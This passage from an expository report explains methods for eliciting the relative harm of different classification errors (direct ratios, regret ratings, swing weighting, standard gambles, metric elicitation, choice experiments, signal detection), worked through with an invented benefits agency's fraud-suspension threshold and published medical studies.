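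A threshold question is convenient because its answer can be used directly in the software. Its main weakness is that respondents need a firm sense of what a probability means. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan gave people descriptions of psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone. The answers depended strongly on the form of the response scale, which suggested to them that people had no consistent quantity in mind. They found the same with forensic clinicians, who make such judgements professionally. A respondent who answers "26%" may therefore just be choosing the middle option on the scale.

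The conversion also magnifies small differences at the ends of the scale. Thresholds of 70% and 75% give *k* values of 0.43 and 0.33, while thresholds of 1% and 2% give 99 and 49. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between a 1% risk and a 2% risk.

The wording of the question matters too. Mittman and colleagues asked their doctors what probability of a clot they would consider "high risk", on a scale from 0% to 10%. The median was 5%, which gives a *k* of 19, close to the 22 from the question about numbers of patients. But a doctor could call 5% "high risk" and still treat patients at 2%. The doctors at these hospitals gave the injections to half of the patients whose predicted risk was 1.25%. Under the stated thresholds, fewer than 4% of patients would have counted as high-risk, but 61% received the drug. The stated number and the practice can't both reflect what the doctors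 think of the harms, and the survey doesn't show which one does.

### Rating regret

Some medical researchers ask about regret instead. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, wanted a method as easy as a rating scale that would still capture a trade-off. They ask a doctor two questions, each on a scale from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret the doctor could feel):

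- how much would you regret failing to give a treatment that, in retrospect, the patient needed?
- how much would you regret giving a treatment that, in retrospect, the patient didn't need?

The first answer divided by the second is *k*. In Tsalatsanis and colleagues' example, a doctor answers 60 and 30, so *k* is 2 and the threshold is 33%. The agency's manager might answer 30 for paying a claim that turns out to be fraudulent and 75 for suspending a claimant who turns out to be honest, so *k* is 30/75, or 0.4. Tsalatsanis and colleagues also show that comparing policies by expected regret gives the same formula as net benefit, so the threshold can be used directly in a decision curve.

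Answers near zero can make the weight extreme or unstable. If a doctor would feel no regret about unnecessary treatment, *k* is infinite and the threshold is 0%, which means treating everybody. (Tsalatsanis and colleagues give 100% for this case, but their formula tends to 0%.) Even moving between 1 and 2 on the second scale changes the weight by a factor of two.

*Intraperitoneal prophylactic drain after pancreaticoduodenectomy* (Ricci, Pecorelli and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 106 Italian surgeons. After removing part of the pancreas, surgeons often leave a drain in the abdomen in case pancreatic fluid leaks. The survey described a patient with a 3.6% risk of a serious leak. Surgeons rated how much they would regret leaving out the drain if the patient then had a leak that needed a further procedure, and how much they would regret placing a drain if no leak occurred. The median rating was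 80 for the missing drain and 1 for the unnecessary one. The middle half of the ratings for an unnecessary drain ran from 1 to 10. If the missing drain is rated 80, the risk threshold for placing a drain is 1.2% when the unnecessary drain is rated 1, and 11% when it is rated 10.

When Ricci and colleagues worked out each surgeon's own threshold, the median was 3% and the mean was 12%. The patient's risk was 3.6%, so whether the group favors placing the drain depends on whether one uses the median or the mean.

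A deeper problem is that regret and harm can differ. Ricci and colleagues cite several randomised studies in which patients with and without a drain had similar rates of complications, especially patients at low risk. If the drain makes little difference, leaving it out does little harm even when a leak follows. A surgeon may still feel terrible about it, or expect colleagues to ask why there was no drain. Fear of bad press could likewise inflate the agency head's ratings.

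Two people who agree about the harms may also differ in how much regret affects them. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* shows mathematically that if regret grows more than in proportion to the difference between what happened and what might have happened, people who are more sensitive to regret will treat at a lower probability of disease.

*Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues, 2014) is the largest comparison of rated and calculated weights. The researchers interviewed 242 doctors in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients with suspected tuberculosis but a negative sputum test. On a 10-point scale, the doctors gave a median harm rating of 9 to leaving a sick patient untreated and 3 to treating a healthy one. The median ratio between the two ratings was 3, which gives a treatment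 threshold of 25%. The median ratio was 8 in India, 2 in Pakistan and 1.4 in Bangladesh.

The same doctors estimated what each error does to patients. Their median estimates were that 65% of untreated patients would die and that treatment would kill 0.7%. Sreeramareddy and colleagues added lasting illness, weighted by how bad the doctors thought it was, and computed a ratio for each doctor. The median ratio was 33, which gives a threshold of about 3%. With published figures in place of the doctors' estimates, the ratio was 16 and the threshold 6%. By either calculation, doctors who followed their ratings would leave untreated many patients they should treat, given their own beliefs about the disease.

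Part of the gap comes from the scale. No two nonzero ratings on a 10-point scale can have a ratio above ten, so a doctor who believed in a ratio of 33 couldn't express it. The calculation also counts only death and illness. It leaves out, for example, the burden of taking the pills for months and the chance that a doctor who settles on tuberculosis overlooks another disease, though it is hard to see how these could account for a factor of eleven.

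In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested whether regret ratings match what people decide. They presented 41 participants, nearly all practising doctors, with six cases of lung clots or leukaemia, and compared each decision with two thresholds, one from the participant's regret ratings and one from published benefits and harms. The regret threshold matched the decisions slightly better, with an odds ratio of 1.49, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). A formula that combined both thresholds matched them best. Their practice of starting the rating slider at 0 for some participants and at 100 for others is worth copying, because it was meant to keep the starting position from pushing every answer the same way.

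Patients have used the scales too. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* set up the choice between hospice care and further treatment as a threshold problem, where the event is death within six months. One error is to refer someone to hospice who would have lived longer, and the other is to keep treating someone who dies within that time. Djulbegovic, Tsalatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting regret improves decision making at the end of life*, then tested a regret-based model with 178 terminally ill patients. The model compared each patient's threshold with a predicted probability of death and suggested a plan. Of these patients, 151 (85%) agreed with the suggestion, and 128 (72%) made the choice the model predicted.

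That is encouraging, since very ill people managed to answer the questions and mostly accepted the result. But it doesn't prove the title's claim that the questions improved decisions. All the patients were in a single cohort, with no randomised group who decided without the scales, and people may agree with a suggestion because it comes from their doctors.

### Weighting more than two harms

The agency has three harms to weigh, and a platform that moderates posts may have twenty. Managers often handle this by dividing 100 points among the harms according to "importance". Suppose the agency's head gives 60 to wrongful suspensions, 30 to undetected frauds and 10 to delays. These scores aren't harm weights, because she hasn't said how many suspensions, frauds or delays each one refers to.

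Swing weighting fixes this by tying the points to stated amounts. The interviewer first writes down the worst and best monthly totals the agency could plausibly get from its settings.

| | Worst | Best | Swing | Her points | Points per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 1.25 |
| Undetected frauds | 280 | 180 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Delays | 700 | 200 | 500 | 25 | 0.05 |

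She then says, "Imagine a month in which all three totals are at their worst. If you could move one of them to its best, which would you choose?" The manager picks suspensions, so that swing gets 100 points. She asks how much bringing undetected frauds down from 280 to 180 is worth compared with that. The manager says half as much, so that swing gets 50 points. The swing in delays gets 25. Dividing each swing's points by its number of cases gives weights of 1.25, 0.5 and 0.05 per case, or 2.5, 1 and 0.1 if an undetected fraud is set to 1.

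Importance scores alone don't determine how many frauds are as bad as one suspension. If the manager's score of 60 is for a difference of 80 suspensions and the score of 30 is for a difference of 100 frauds, one suspension is as bad as 2.5 frauds. If the realistic settings differ by only 8 suspensions, and still by 100 frauds, the same scores make one suspension as bad as 25 frauds. The manager would probably have given the same scores in both cases, because nobody mentioned the totals.

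Swing weighting assumes that every case in the range is equally bad, so sparing the first honest claimant is worth as much as sparing the eightieth. Its main practical weakness is that people pay too little attention to the size of the swing. A manager who thinks "suspensions are terrible" may give them 100 points whether the swing is 80 or 8, which brings back the problem the method is meant to solve. The interviewer can test for this by changing one range and asking again.

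The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, compares harms two at a time. The manager answers questions such as "Which is worse, a wrongful suspension or an undetected fraud, and by how much?" on a scale where 1 means equally bad, 3 moderately worse, 5 strongly worse, 7 very strongly worse and 9 extremely worse. Three harms need three comparisons. Suppose she rates a suspension moderately worse than a fraud (3), a fraud strongly worse than a delay (5), and a suspension extremely worse than a delay (9).

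The interviewer enters the answers in a table, with 1 for each harm against itself and the reciprocal for each comparison in the other direction, such as 1/3 for a fraud against a suspension. The weight of a harm is the geometric mean of its row, which for three entries is the cube root of their product. (Saaty used a more complicated calculation, but for three harms the result is the same.)

| | Suspension | Fraud | Delay | Geometric mean |
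|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3.00 |
| Fraud | 1/3 | 1 | 5 | 1.19 |
| Delay | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.28 |

With a fraud set to 1, a suspension has a weight of about 2.5 and a delay about 0.24. The suspension weight agrees with her other answers, but a delay now counts more than twice as much as before. One reason is that the scale stops at 9, so if she thinks 25 delays are as bad as one suspension, the method can't record that. The other is that Saaty set "strongly" to 5, though she might have meant ten times as bad. An interviewer can avoid both problems by asking for plain ratios without a limit, which amounts to asking the direct ratio question about every pair.

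Asking about every pair can expose inconsistent answers. If a manager says a suspension is 3 times as bad as a fraud and a fraud is 5 times as bad as a delay, a suspension should be 15 times as bad as a delay, so an answer of 9 is inconsistent. Saaty's consistency ratio, which a later section explains, measures such discrepancies. But the number of questions grows quickly. Ten harms make 45 pairs, and a tired manager will start to answer without thinking.

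### Gambles, people and money

Health economists have long had to compare how bad different illnesses are, and their methods transfer fairly easily to an agency. One is the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between a certain outcome and a risky one. In the medical version, a patient can either stay in poor health or take a treatment that brings either full health or death. The higher the risk of death the patient would accept, the worse the illness must be.

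In the agency's version, the worst outcome is a wrongful suspension, and the question is: "Suppose you can either have one undetected fraud for certain or take a chance in which the agency wrongly suspends one honest claimant with probability *q* and otherwise nothing bad happens. At what *q* would you find the two equally bad?" If she says 40%, one fraud is 0.4 times as bad as one suspension, which gives the agency's *k* directly. If the question uses a delay instead of a fraud, the answer that fits her other weights is 4%.

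Her answer also depends on how she feels about taking chances. A cautious manager might refuse to gamble with somebody's rent unless *q* was 25% or less, which would make a suspension 4 times as bad as a fraud. That caution may be reasonable for one decision, but luck mostly evens out over thousands of claims, so there it only distorts the weight. Tsalatsanis and colleagues also describe the standard gamble as slow, hard to understand and known to produce biased answers. They say the same of the time trade-off, in which a patient says how many years of healthy life would be as good as a longer period of illness.

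In the person trade-off, the respondent chooses between helping two groups of people. An interviewer might say, "One improvement to the system would spare 100 honest claimants a wrongful suspension. Another would spare some number of honest claimants a ten-day delay. The agency can make only one. How large must the second group be before you find the choice hard?" If the respondent says 2,500, then one suspension is as bad as 25 delays. If the second improvement prevents frauds instead, an answer of 250 means one suspension is as bad as 2.5 frauds, the usual ratio.

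This is closer to an operator's actual job than a gamble is, because she makes decisions for many other people. But her answer can mix how bad a harm is with what she considers fair. She might want to help the suspended claimants first because they are poorer, or refuse to let any number of short delays outweigh a missed rent payment. Those may be good reasons for a policy, but they aren't reasons to think each suspension is worse than she would otherwise say. Comparisons with fraud are also awkward because the €3,000 is a tiny loss to each of many taxpayers.

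Willingness-to-pay questions measure every harm in money. The manager is asked, "What is the most the agency should spend to prevent one wrongful suspension?" and she says €7,500. An undetected fraud costs €3,000, so the ratio is again 2.5 if the lost money is the only harm she sees in fraud. If she also worries that fraud undermines public trust in benefits, she should put a price on preventing the whole harm, which may be well above €3,000.

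The weakness of this method is that the amount depends on who pays and how much money they have. If the interviewer asked claimants what they would pay to avoid a suspension, the poorest would name the smallest sums, even though they would suffer most. Asking about the agency's budget avoids this problem, but the answer may then change when the budget does.

A cost-effectiveness model that Mittman and colleagues used as a comparison shows how much a price can matter. Health is measured in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year of life in full health. If a hospital will pay up to $100,000 for each such year, it should give the injections to patients whose risk of a clot is at least 1.0%. If cost doesn't matter, the threshold falls to 0.3%, and every patient in the study qualifies. So *k* is 99 in the first case and 332 in the second, although the drug and the medical harms are the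 same.

### Software with a field for the costs

Some existing software lets engineers enter harm weights. *Threshy* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for developers who buy predictions from an online service and have to choose a decision threshold. The developer uploads past cases with the right answers and can enter costs for correct and false predictions. The tool then suggests a threshold, which the developer can adjust by hand.

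Cummaudo and colleagues give the example of a fictitious developer, Nina, who is building a tomato-picking robot for a farmer named Lucy. Missing a ripe tomato hardly matters because the robot passes twice a week, but picking an unripe one is expensive because Lucy can't sell it. Nina asks Lucy for the costs, and the two of them have to work out how Lucy should arrive at a number. Their tool, Threshy, does the arithmetic once somebody has the costs, and its form at least makes a developer notice that they are needed. But entering them is optional, and Cummaudo and colleagues had not yet tried the tool with practitioners.

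Google's What-If Tool, a program for examining how a model behaves, has a similar setting called the cost ratio. *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds*, the tool's guide to the setting, explains which way to move it. In its example, failing to send a patient to intensive care may endanger the patient's life, while sending one there needlessly is expensive, so one could argue that the miss is worse. The guide includes neither a question about how much worse it is nor a way to find out. The default is 1.0, which makes both errors equally bad.

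A user who has done an interview can still enter the wrong number, because the tool defines the ratio as the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative, which is the inverse of *k*. The agency should enter 2.5. If someone enters the *k* of 0.4 instead, the best cut-off drops from 71% to about 29%, and the agency starts suspending people who are probably honest. Both tools only provide a box for the number. An interviewer could help the manager choose it by asking two or three of the questions above and showing how many people each answer would suspend.

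### Why severity times likelihood doesn't give a weight

Many organisations already have numbers that look like harm weights. In their risk registers, they score each harm from 1 to 5 for both severity and likelihood, then multiply the two scores. A framework from SCSP, an American think tank, does this for AI systems. According to SCSP's *Calculating Magnitude of Each Specific Harm/Benefit*, a user can compare the products for a system's harms with similar products for its benefits. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) multiply likelihood and impact by a third factor for how well the organisation controls the risk.

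Suppose the agency scores a wrongful suspension 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, and an undetected fraud 3 and 4. Multiplying the scores gives 10 and 12, so fraud ranks as the bigger risk. These products can't serve as weights, because the cost-loss model already includes likelihood and would count it twice.

Using only the severity scores doesn't help. A suspension would be 5/3 as bad as a fraud, which puts the threshold at 62.5%, not 71%. But the 5 and the 3 only show that a suspension is worse than a fraud, not how much worse. An official who numbered the same five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would be giving the same information, and the ratio would be four. Multiplying those severity scores by the old likelihood scores gives 32 for suspension and 16 for fraud, which changes the order of the two risks. A 1-to-5 scale also can't make one harm more than five times as bad as another, while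 the agency's head thinks a suspension is as bad as 25 delays.

Murphy and Matthews list 64 observable factors to make the scores less subjective. As a rule of thumb, each relevant factor raises a score by one level. In their example, exposure of sensitive data gets an impact of at least 4 because there are many users and the data are both very sensitive and very valuable. Two assessors may well agree more often this way. But the 4 is a count of factors, and one of them is the number of people affected, which a weight for a single case should leave out. Their formula also multiplies by 1 minus a fifth of the control score, so an organisation that gives its own controls the top score of 5 brings any risk score to zero, even for a catastrophic risk.

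One option in the SCSP framework is to average all the harms in a category, such as physical injury. If a system can cause one serious injury and somebody adds a trivial one to the list, the average goes down even though the system is no safer. SCSP also allows weighted sums, which avoid this problem, but somebody has to supply the weights.

These frameworks help a team list the harms and decide which to examine first, which is mostly what their designers want from them. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that theirs still needs testing in real organisations. An interview about weights should begin with the list of harms, but the frameworks' scores shouldn't go into the software.

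### Choosing a method

For a system with one cut-off and two kinds of error, the ratio and threshold questions together take a few minutes. The interviewer can compare the stated threshold with 1/(1 + *k*) during the interview and discuss any gap. With three or more harms, swing weighting suits an operator best because it uses monthly totals she already sees in her reports. Regret ratings are quick, but the interviewer should ask whether the manager is rating the claimant's loss or her own embarrassment. The next section describes methods that infer weights from choices between whole sets of errors.

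| Method | What it asks | What it assumes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratio | How many of one error are as bad as one of the other? | She can judge a ratio with nothing else to go on | *k*, or its inverse |
| Threshold | At what probability should the system act? | Probabilities have a definite meaning for her | A cut-off *t*, with *k* = (1 − *t*)/*t* |
| Regret ratings | How much would you regret each error, from 0 to 100? | Regret is proportional to harm | *k*, as one rating divided by the other |
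| Swing weighting | How much is it worth to move each total from worst to best? | Harm rises evenly with the number of cases, and she attends to the ranges | A weight per case for every harm |
| Analytic hierarchy process | Which of two harms is worse, and how strongly, from 1 to 9? | The words match the numbers, and no harm is over nine times as bad as another | Weights for all harms, and a measure of contradictions |
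| Standard gamble | What risk of the worst harm is as bad as a lesser harm for certain? | She is neutral about taking chances | The lesser harm as a fraction of the worst |
| Person trade-off | How many people in one group balance 100 in another? | Her views on fairness don't affect the answer | A ratio of harms per person |
| Willingness to pay | What is the most the agency should spend to prevent one case? | The budget doesn't affect the ratio | A price for each harm, and so a ratio |
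| Severity × likelihood | How severe and how likely is each harm, from 1 to 5? | The gaps between levels are known and equal | A rough order of priority, and no harm weight |

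## Can weights be inferred from choices instead?

An operator who can't say how many undetected frauds are as bad as one wrongful suspension may still know which of two systems she would rather run. Her choice puts a limit on the weight. At the invented agency, raising the cut-off for suspension from 50% to 71% spares 80 honest claimants and lets 100 more frauds through each month. If the manager prefers the higher cut-off, she must think a wrongful suspension is at least 100/80 = 1.25 times as bad as an undetected fraud. More comparisons can narrow the range without requiring her to state a number.

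### Metric elicitation

Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues turned this idea into a search procedure called metric elicitation in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2019). The user compares the confusion matrices of two classifiers (systems that sort cases into categories) and picks the classifier she prefers. An algorithm uses her answer to choose the next pair. The procedure uses comparisons because people are often inaccurate when scoring things on an absolute scale.

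The algorithm shows only error counts that some classifier can achieve. It leaves out any classifier that another one beats on both kinds of error, since everybody would reject it. If the agency's model is calibrated, the remaining candidates are the ones the agency gets by moving the cut-off from 0% to 100%. Hiranandani and colleagues call these candidates the upper boundary of the achievable confusion matrices.

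Each weight has one best point on that boundary. Suppose the agency raises the cut-off in small steps. A step at cut-off *t* releases claims with a fraud probability of about *t*, so the agency lets through *t*/(1 − *t*) more frauds for every honest claimant it spares. That ratio is 1 at a cut-off of 50%, 2.5 at 71.4% and 9 at 90%. For a manager with a weight of 2.5, results improve with each step up to 71.4% and get worse with each step after that, so her preference has a single peak.

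The argument only holds if scores are spread smoothly. If no claims scored between 60% and 80%, every cut-off in that range would produce the same errors, and the algorithm couldn't distinguish a weight of 1.5 from a weight of 4. Real data always have small gaps like this. Hiranandani and colleagues note that the resulting bumps in the boundary can make a user's answers appear out of order, so their algorithm has a default direction for such cases.

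Because there is a single peak, the search can be short. If the manager prefers a 75% cut-off to both 50% and 100%, her best cut-off must lie between 50% and 100%, so the algorithm can discard the rest. In each round, the algorithm spaces five cut-offs evenly across the remaining range, has the user make the four comparisons between neighbours, and keeps half of the range. Making the answer ten times as precise takes a little over three more rounds, or about 13 more comparisons. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth in the number of questions.

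### Four rounds at the agency

The table shows the agency's errors for a year with 120,000 claims, 6,000 of them fraudulent. The last column applies the manager's weight of 2.5. The algorithm is not given that weight, only which cut-offs she prefers.

| Cut-off | Wrongful suspensions | Undetected frauds | Total harm, in frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 114,000 | 0 | 285,000 |
| 25% | 5,000 | 260 | 12,760 |
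| 50% | 1,200 | 2,160 | 5,160 |
| 62.5% | 315 | 3,215 | 4,002.5 |
| 65.6% | 277 | 3,280 | 3,972.5 |
| 68.75% | 255 | 3,325 | 3,962.5 |
| 71.9% | 238 | 3,365 | 3,960 |
| 75% | 225 | 3,400 | 3,962.5 |
| 81.25% | 205 | 3,470 | 3,982.5 |
| 87.5% | 180 | 3,600 | 4,050 |
| 100% | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

In the first round she compares 25% with 0%, 50% with 25%, 75% with 50%, and 100% with 75%. She prefers the higher cut-off each time except the last, so the algorithm treats 75% as the best of the five and keeps the range from 50% to 100%.

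| Round | Cut-offs shown | Her favourite | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 75% | 50–100% |
| 2 | 50, 62.5, 75, 87.5, 100% | 75% | 62.5–87.5% |
| 3 | 62.5, 68.75, 75, 81.25, 87.5% | 68.75% (tied with 75%) | 62.5–75% |
| 4 | 62.5, 65.6, 68.75, 71.9, 75% | 71.9% | 68.75–75% |

After 16 comparisons, her threshold is between 68.75% and 75%, so she considers a wrongful suspension between 2.2 and 3 times as bad as an undetected fraud. The threshold midpoint gives a weight of 2.56, close to her true weight of 2.5.

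The third round is a tie because the 75% cut-off spares 30 more claimants than the 68.75% one but lets 75 more frauds through. If she picked 75%, the algorithm would keep the range from 68.75% to 81.25%, and the fourth round would still end at 68.75% to 75%. The overlap between possible ranges gives some protection against mistaken choices.

The late questions are hard, though. In the fourth round she must choose between 255 suspensions with 3,325 frauds and 238 suspensions with 3,365 frauds. By her own weight, these options differ by the equivalent of 2.5 frauds a year, so a real manager would be guessing. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for wrong answers when two options are nearly equal, and they prove a limit on the resulting error in the weight. Asking more questions doesn't reduce the error from these wrong answers. To halve it, the user would have to notice differences a quarter as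 large. But an agency that gets the threshold slightly wrong loses very little.

They tested the procedure with a computer that answered in place of the user, using weights they had set in advance. The search recovered all eight of the weights they list to within 0.01. This confirms the mathematics but does not show whether people can answer the questions.

### Ten people and a cancer test

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) were the first to test the procedure with people, in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. The task was cancer diagnosis, using a public dataset of 699 breast tumours, each described by nine features. They trained a simple model on half of the cases and counted its errors on the other half at thresholds from 0 to 1.

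The ten subjects were aged 25 to 28, and all had university degrees. Five had no knowledge of machine learning, and two reported some knowledge of health care. Each took part over a video call with a shared screen. The website first explained the task and asked practice questions about confusion matrices. It then showed two matrices side by side, each as a flow chart and a bar chart with numbers per 100 patients, above a button marked "I prefer this one". The search stopped once the range of thresholds was narrower than 0.05, which takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons.

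The website then showed the subjects 15 random pairs without telling them that anything had changed. Ali and colleagues counted how often the recovered weight predicted the choice.

| Subject | Recovered threshold | *k* (harm of a miss, in false alarms) | Fresh choices predicted, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 7 | 13 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 6.1 | 15 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 14.1% | 6.1 | 15 |
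| 5 | 32.8% | 2.0 | 11 |
| 6 | 3.1% | 31 | 13 |
| 7 | 3.1% | 31 | 15 |
| 8 | 35.9% | 1.8 | 13 |
| 9 | 12.5% | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 14.1% | 6.1 | 13 |

The weights predicted 136 of the 150 choices, or 91%. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is hard to judge without a baseline. Random pairs are often easy, and quite different weights can give the same answers. For example, weights of 5 and 2.5 give the same answer for 43 (80%) of the 54 untied pairs among the agency's eleven cut-offs above. The study shows that people can answer such questions fairly consistently, but it doesn't show that *k* is 7 rather than, say, 4.

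In interviews afterwards, every subject knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two matrices was easier than naming a ratio. Ali and colleagues take this as support for the method, but one would expect the same answers from people who have no definite weight and settle on one during the session. Repeating the search a week later would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers didn't do this.

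Their recommendations for the next study were:

- reverse the flow chart, so that it starts from how many patients have cancer and ends with the predictions;
- drop the bar chart, because subjects stopped looking at it after a few rounds;
- ask people to guess the cost of a miss directly, as a baseline;
- show the share of cancers that each system catches, as well as the counts;
- describe what each error does to a patient, for example financially and emotionally.

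The last of these seems the most important. If one subject imagined that a false alarm leads to a second scan and another imagined that it leads to chemotherapy, they were weighing different harms, so some of the spread from 1.8 to 31 may not reflect differences in values.

### Back to simulated users

Later work on the method has developed the mathematics more than it has tested the method on people. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) added features such as price and speed, which a confusion matrix leaves out. Its algorithm runs a separate search for each weight after the first. On synthetic data, it recovered four weights with 120 comparisons and six weights with 200. Each search took 40 comparisons because the precision was set to 0.001. With the tolerance that Ali and colleagues used, the totals would be 60 and 100, which is still a lot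 to ask of a busy manager.

The extension also assumes that each feature matters in proportion to its amount and that the designer knows how much accuracy a cheaper or faster system gives up. Bhateja and colleagues simply chose a curve for that trade-off. Real users, unlike simulated ones, may also be unsure of their own preferences. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest surveying users beforehand to make them think about what matters.

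Another possibility is to show people cases instead of counts. In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) consider classifiers that may name several possible answers when they are unsure, such as "shirt or coat". The weight is how much vagueness a user will accept for fewer mistakes. They argue that people without training in classification may find tables of proportions hard to compare. Their procedure instead shows real items on which two classifiers differ, chosen so that a user with the weight being tested would find the two classifiers equally good. On six datasets, each question needed between 4 and 12 items. However, their user was also simulated, and they leave tests with people to future work.

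The agency's equivalent would be to show the manager a dozen old claims with both systems' decisions. She would see what an error means to someone, which a count of 255 doesn't convey. But she might choose between the systems on the basis of one heartbreaking file.

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes an experiment with a related method, which recommends policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients and doesn't use confusion matrices. Workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks answered some comparisons selected by an algorithm and others drawn at random. Each set of answers produced a recommended policy, and participants finished by choosing which of the two they preferred. A study of metric elicitation could copy this design because it includes the baseline that Ali and colleagues lacked.

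### Discrete choice experiments

Health economists have asked large numbers of people to choose between imperfect tests. In a discrete choice experiment, each option is a bundle of attributes, such as the number of missed cancers and the number of false alarms, and the researchers vary the levels from question to question. They then fit a model that gives each option a score. With two attributes, the fitted score might be

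score = −0.30 × misses − 0.02 × false alarms

and the probability of choosing option A over option B is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. Suppose A has one more miss than B but five fewer false alarms. Then *d* is −0.30 + 0.10 = −0.20, and the model predicts that 45% of people choose A. If A has 15 fewer false alarms, *d* is zero and people split evenly. One miss is therefore as bad as 15 false alarms, which is also the ratio of the coefficients, 0.30/0.02.

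The coefficients on their own are not weights, because their size also depends on how consistently people choose. If the same people answered more carelessly, both coefficients might fall by half, to 0.15 and 0.01, but their ratio would still be 15.

When options have too many attributes, people ignore some of them. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* began with thirteen attributes and kept four: false positives, false negatives, deaths, and overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm).

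Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, used the same four and added the number of cancers diagnosed and prevented. They surveyed 1,018 British adults. Each answered nine questions, choosing between two screening programmes and no screening, with outcomes given per 1,000 people over a lifetime. In the larger of their two samples, the coefficients were −0.022 for each false negative and −0.002 for each false positive, so one miss was about as bad as 11 false alarms. A coefficient printed as 0.002 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025, so from rounding alone the ratio could be anywhere from about 9 to 15.

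An operator couldn't use even an exact ratio directly as *k* in the threshold formula. Deaths had their own coefficient, −0.270, so the 11 covers the false reassurance and delay from a missed cancer but leaves out the worst consequence, any death that results.

Most respondents also didn't weigh the harms as the formula assumes. About two-thirds chose mainly by the number of deaths prevented, and under the fitted model they had a 76% to 92% chance of accepting a programme with only harms. Around a quarter traded benefits against harms. The average ratio combines these groups and may describe few of the respondents.

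Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, found a similar reluctance to trade. They asked 72 patients and 50 professionals to choose between a standard bowel scan and one that would find one more cancer per 5,000 people but raise more false alarms. The number of additional false alarms varied between questions, which came in random order. The highest number a participant accepted was their tipping point, so this method needs no fitted model. The median tipping point was 1,250 false alarms for professionals and 4,250 for patients. The patients' figure was the highest on offer, and 30 participants, 27 of them patients, would not give up the extra detection even at that number.

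A false alarm in this study meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, and Boone and colleagues told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. A patient who accepted 4,250 false alarms was therefore accepting eight or nine perforations to find one cancer. The researchers showed additional slides about the possible harms to anyone who accepted the worst version of the scan, and about a third of those people then agreed to trade. So some of the extreme weights came from people who hadn't thought about what the false alarms would involve.

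A discrete choice experiment suits an agency that wants the views of several hundred claimants or taxpayers. A series of tipping-point questions is more practical for one manager, because a choice experiment would require her to answer dozens of questions to fit a reliable model to her choices alone.

### Reading weights from past decisions

An operator who has decided cases for years has already made thousands of choices. Inferring weights from those choices removes the need for an interview and avoids the problem that people may respond differently to a risk described to them than to one they have experienced.

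Signal detection theory, a model from psychology and engineering, treats a decision as a cut-off on the strength of the evidence. The cut-off, β, is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is real than if it isn't. Someone who wanted to make as few errors as possible would set β equal to the odds against the event. At the agency, 5% of claims are fraudulent, so those odds are 19 to 1. A manager who suspends only when the probability of fraud is above 71.4% requires odds of 2.5 to 1 in favour of fraud, so she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 2.5, or 47.5. Dividing that by 19, the error-minimising β, recovers her weight of 2.5 for a wrongful suspension.

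Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, calls this quotient the "benefits–harms ratio" and proposes it for people who are unable or reluctant to state their weights. He applied it to 28 emergency doctors who had decided which injured patients needed a trauma centre. The ratio ranged from 16 to 45 across the middle 90% of doctors, so the ratio applied to a patient could differ nearly threefold depending on who was on duty. Herzog's formula puts the harm of a false alarm in the numerator, although the name suggests the opposite, and it is unclear from his abstract which way to read the 16 and the 45.

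Error rates alone can't replace this calculation, because they also depend on skill. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* analysed the decisions of 168 emergency doctors about written cases. Many could barely tell severe injuries from minor ones, and most also had a high threshold for sending anyone to a trauma centre. Both problems leave badly injured patients in the wrong hospital, but only the second could reflect how doctors weight the harms. *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* criticises conventional counts of wrong transfers for the same reason.

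The calculation also needs the right base rate. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out that in signal detection theory, setting a cut-off requires knowing how common the event is, and so does interpreting one. Suppose half of a researcher's test cases are severe, so the neutral β is 1. A doctor used to seeing one severe case in twenty may apply her usual β of 19. The researcher would conclude that she thinks a needless transfer is 19 times as bad as a missed injury, when she thinks they are equally bad.

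### Inverse decision theory

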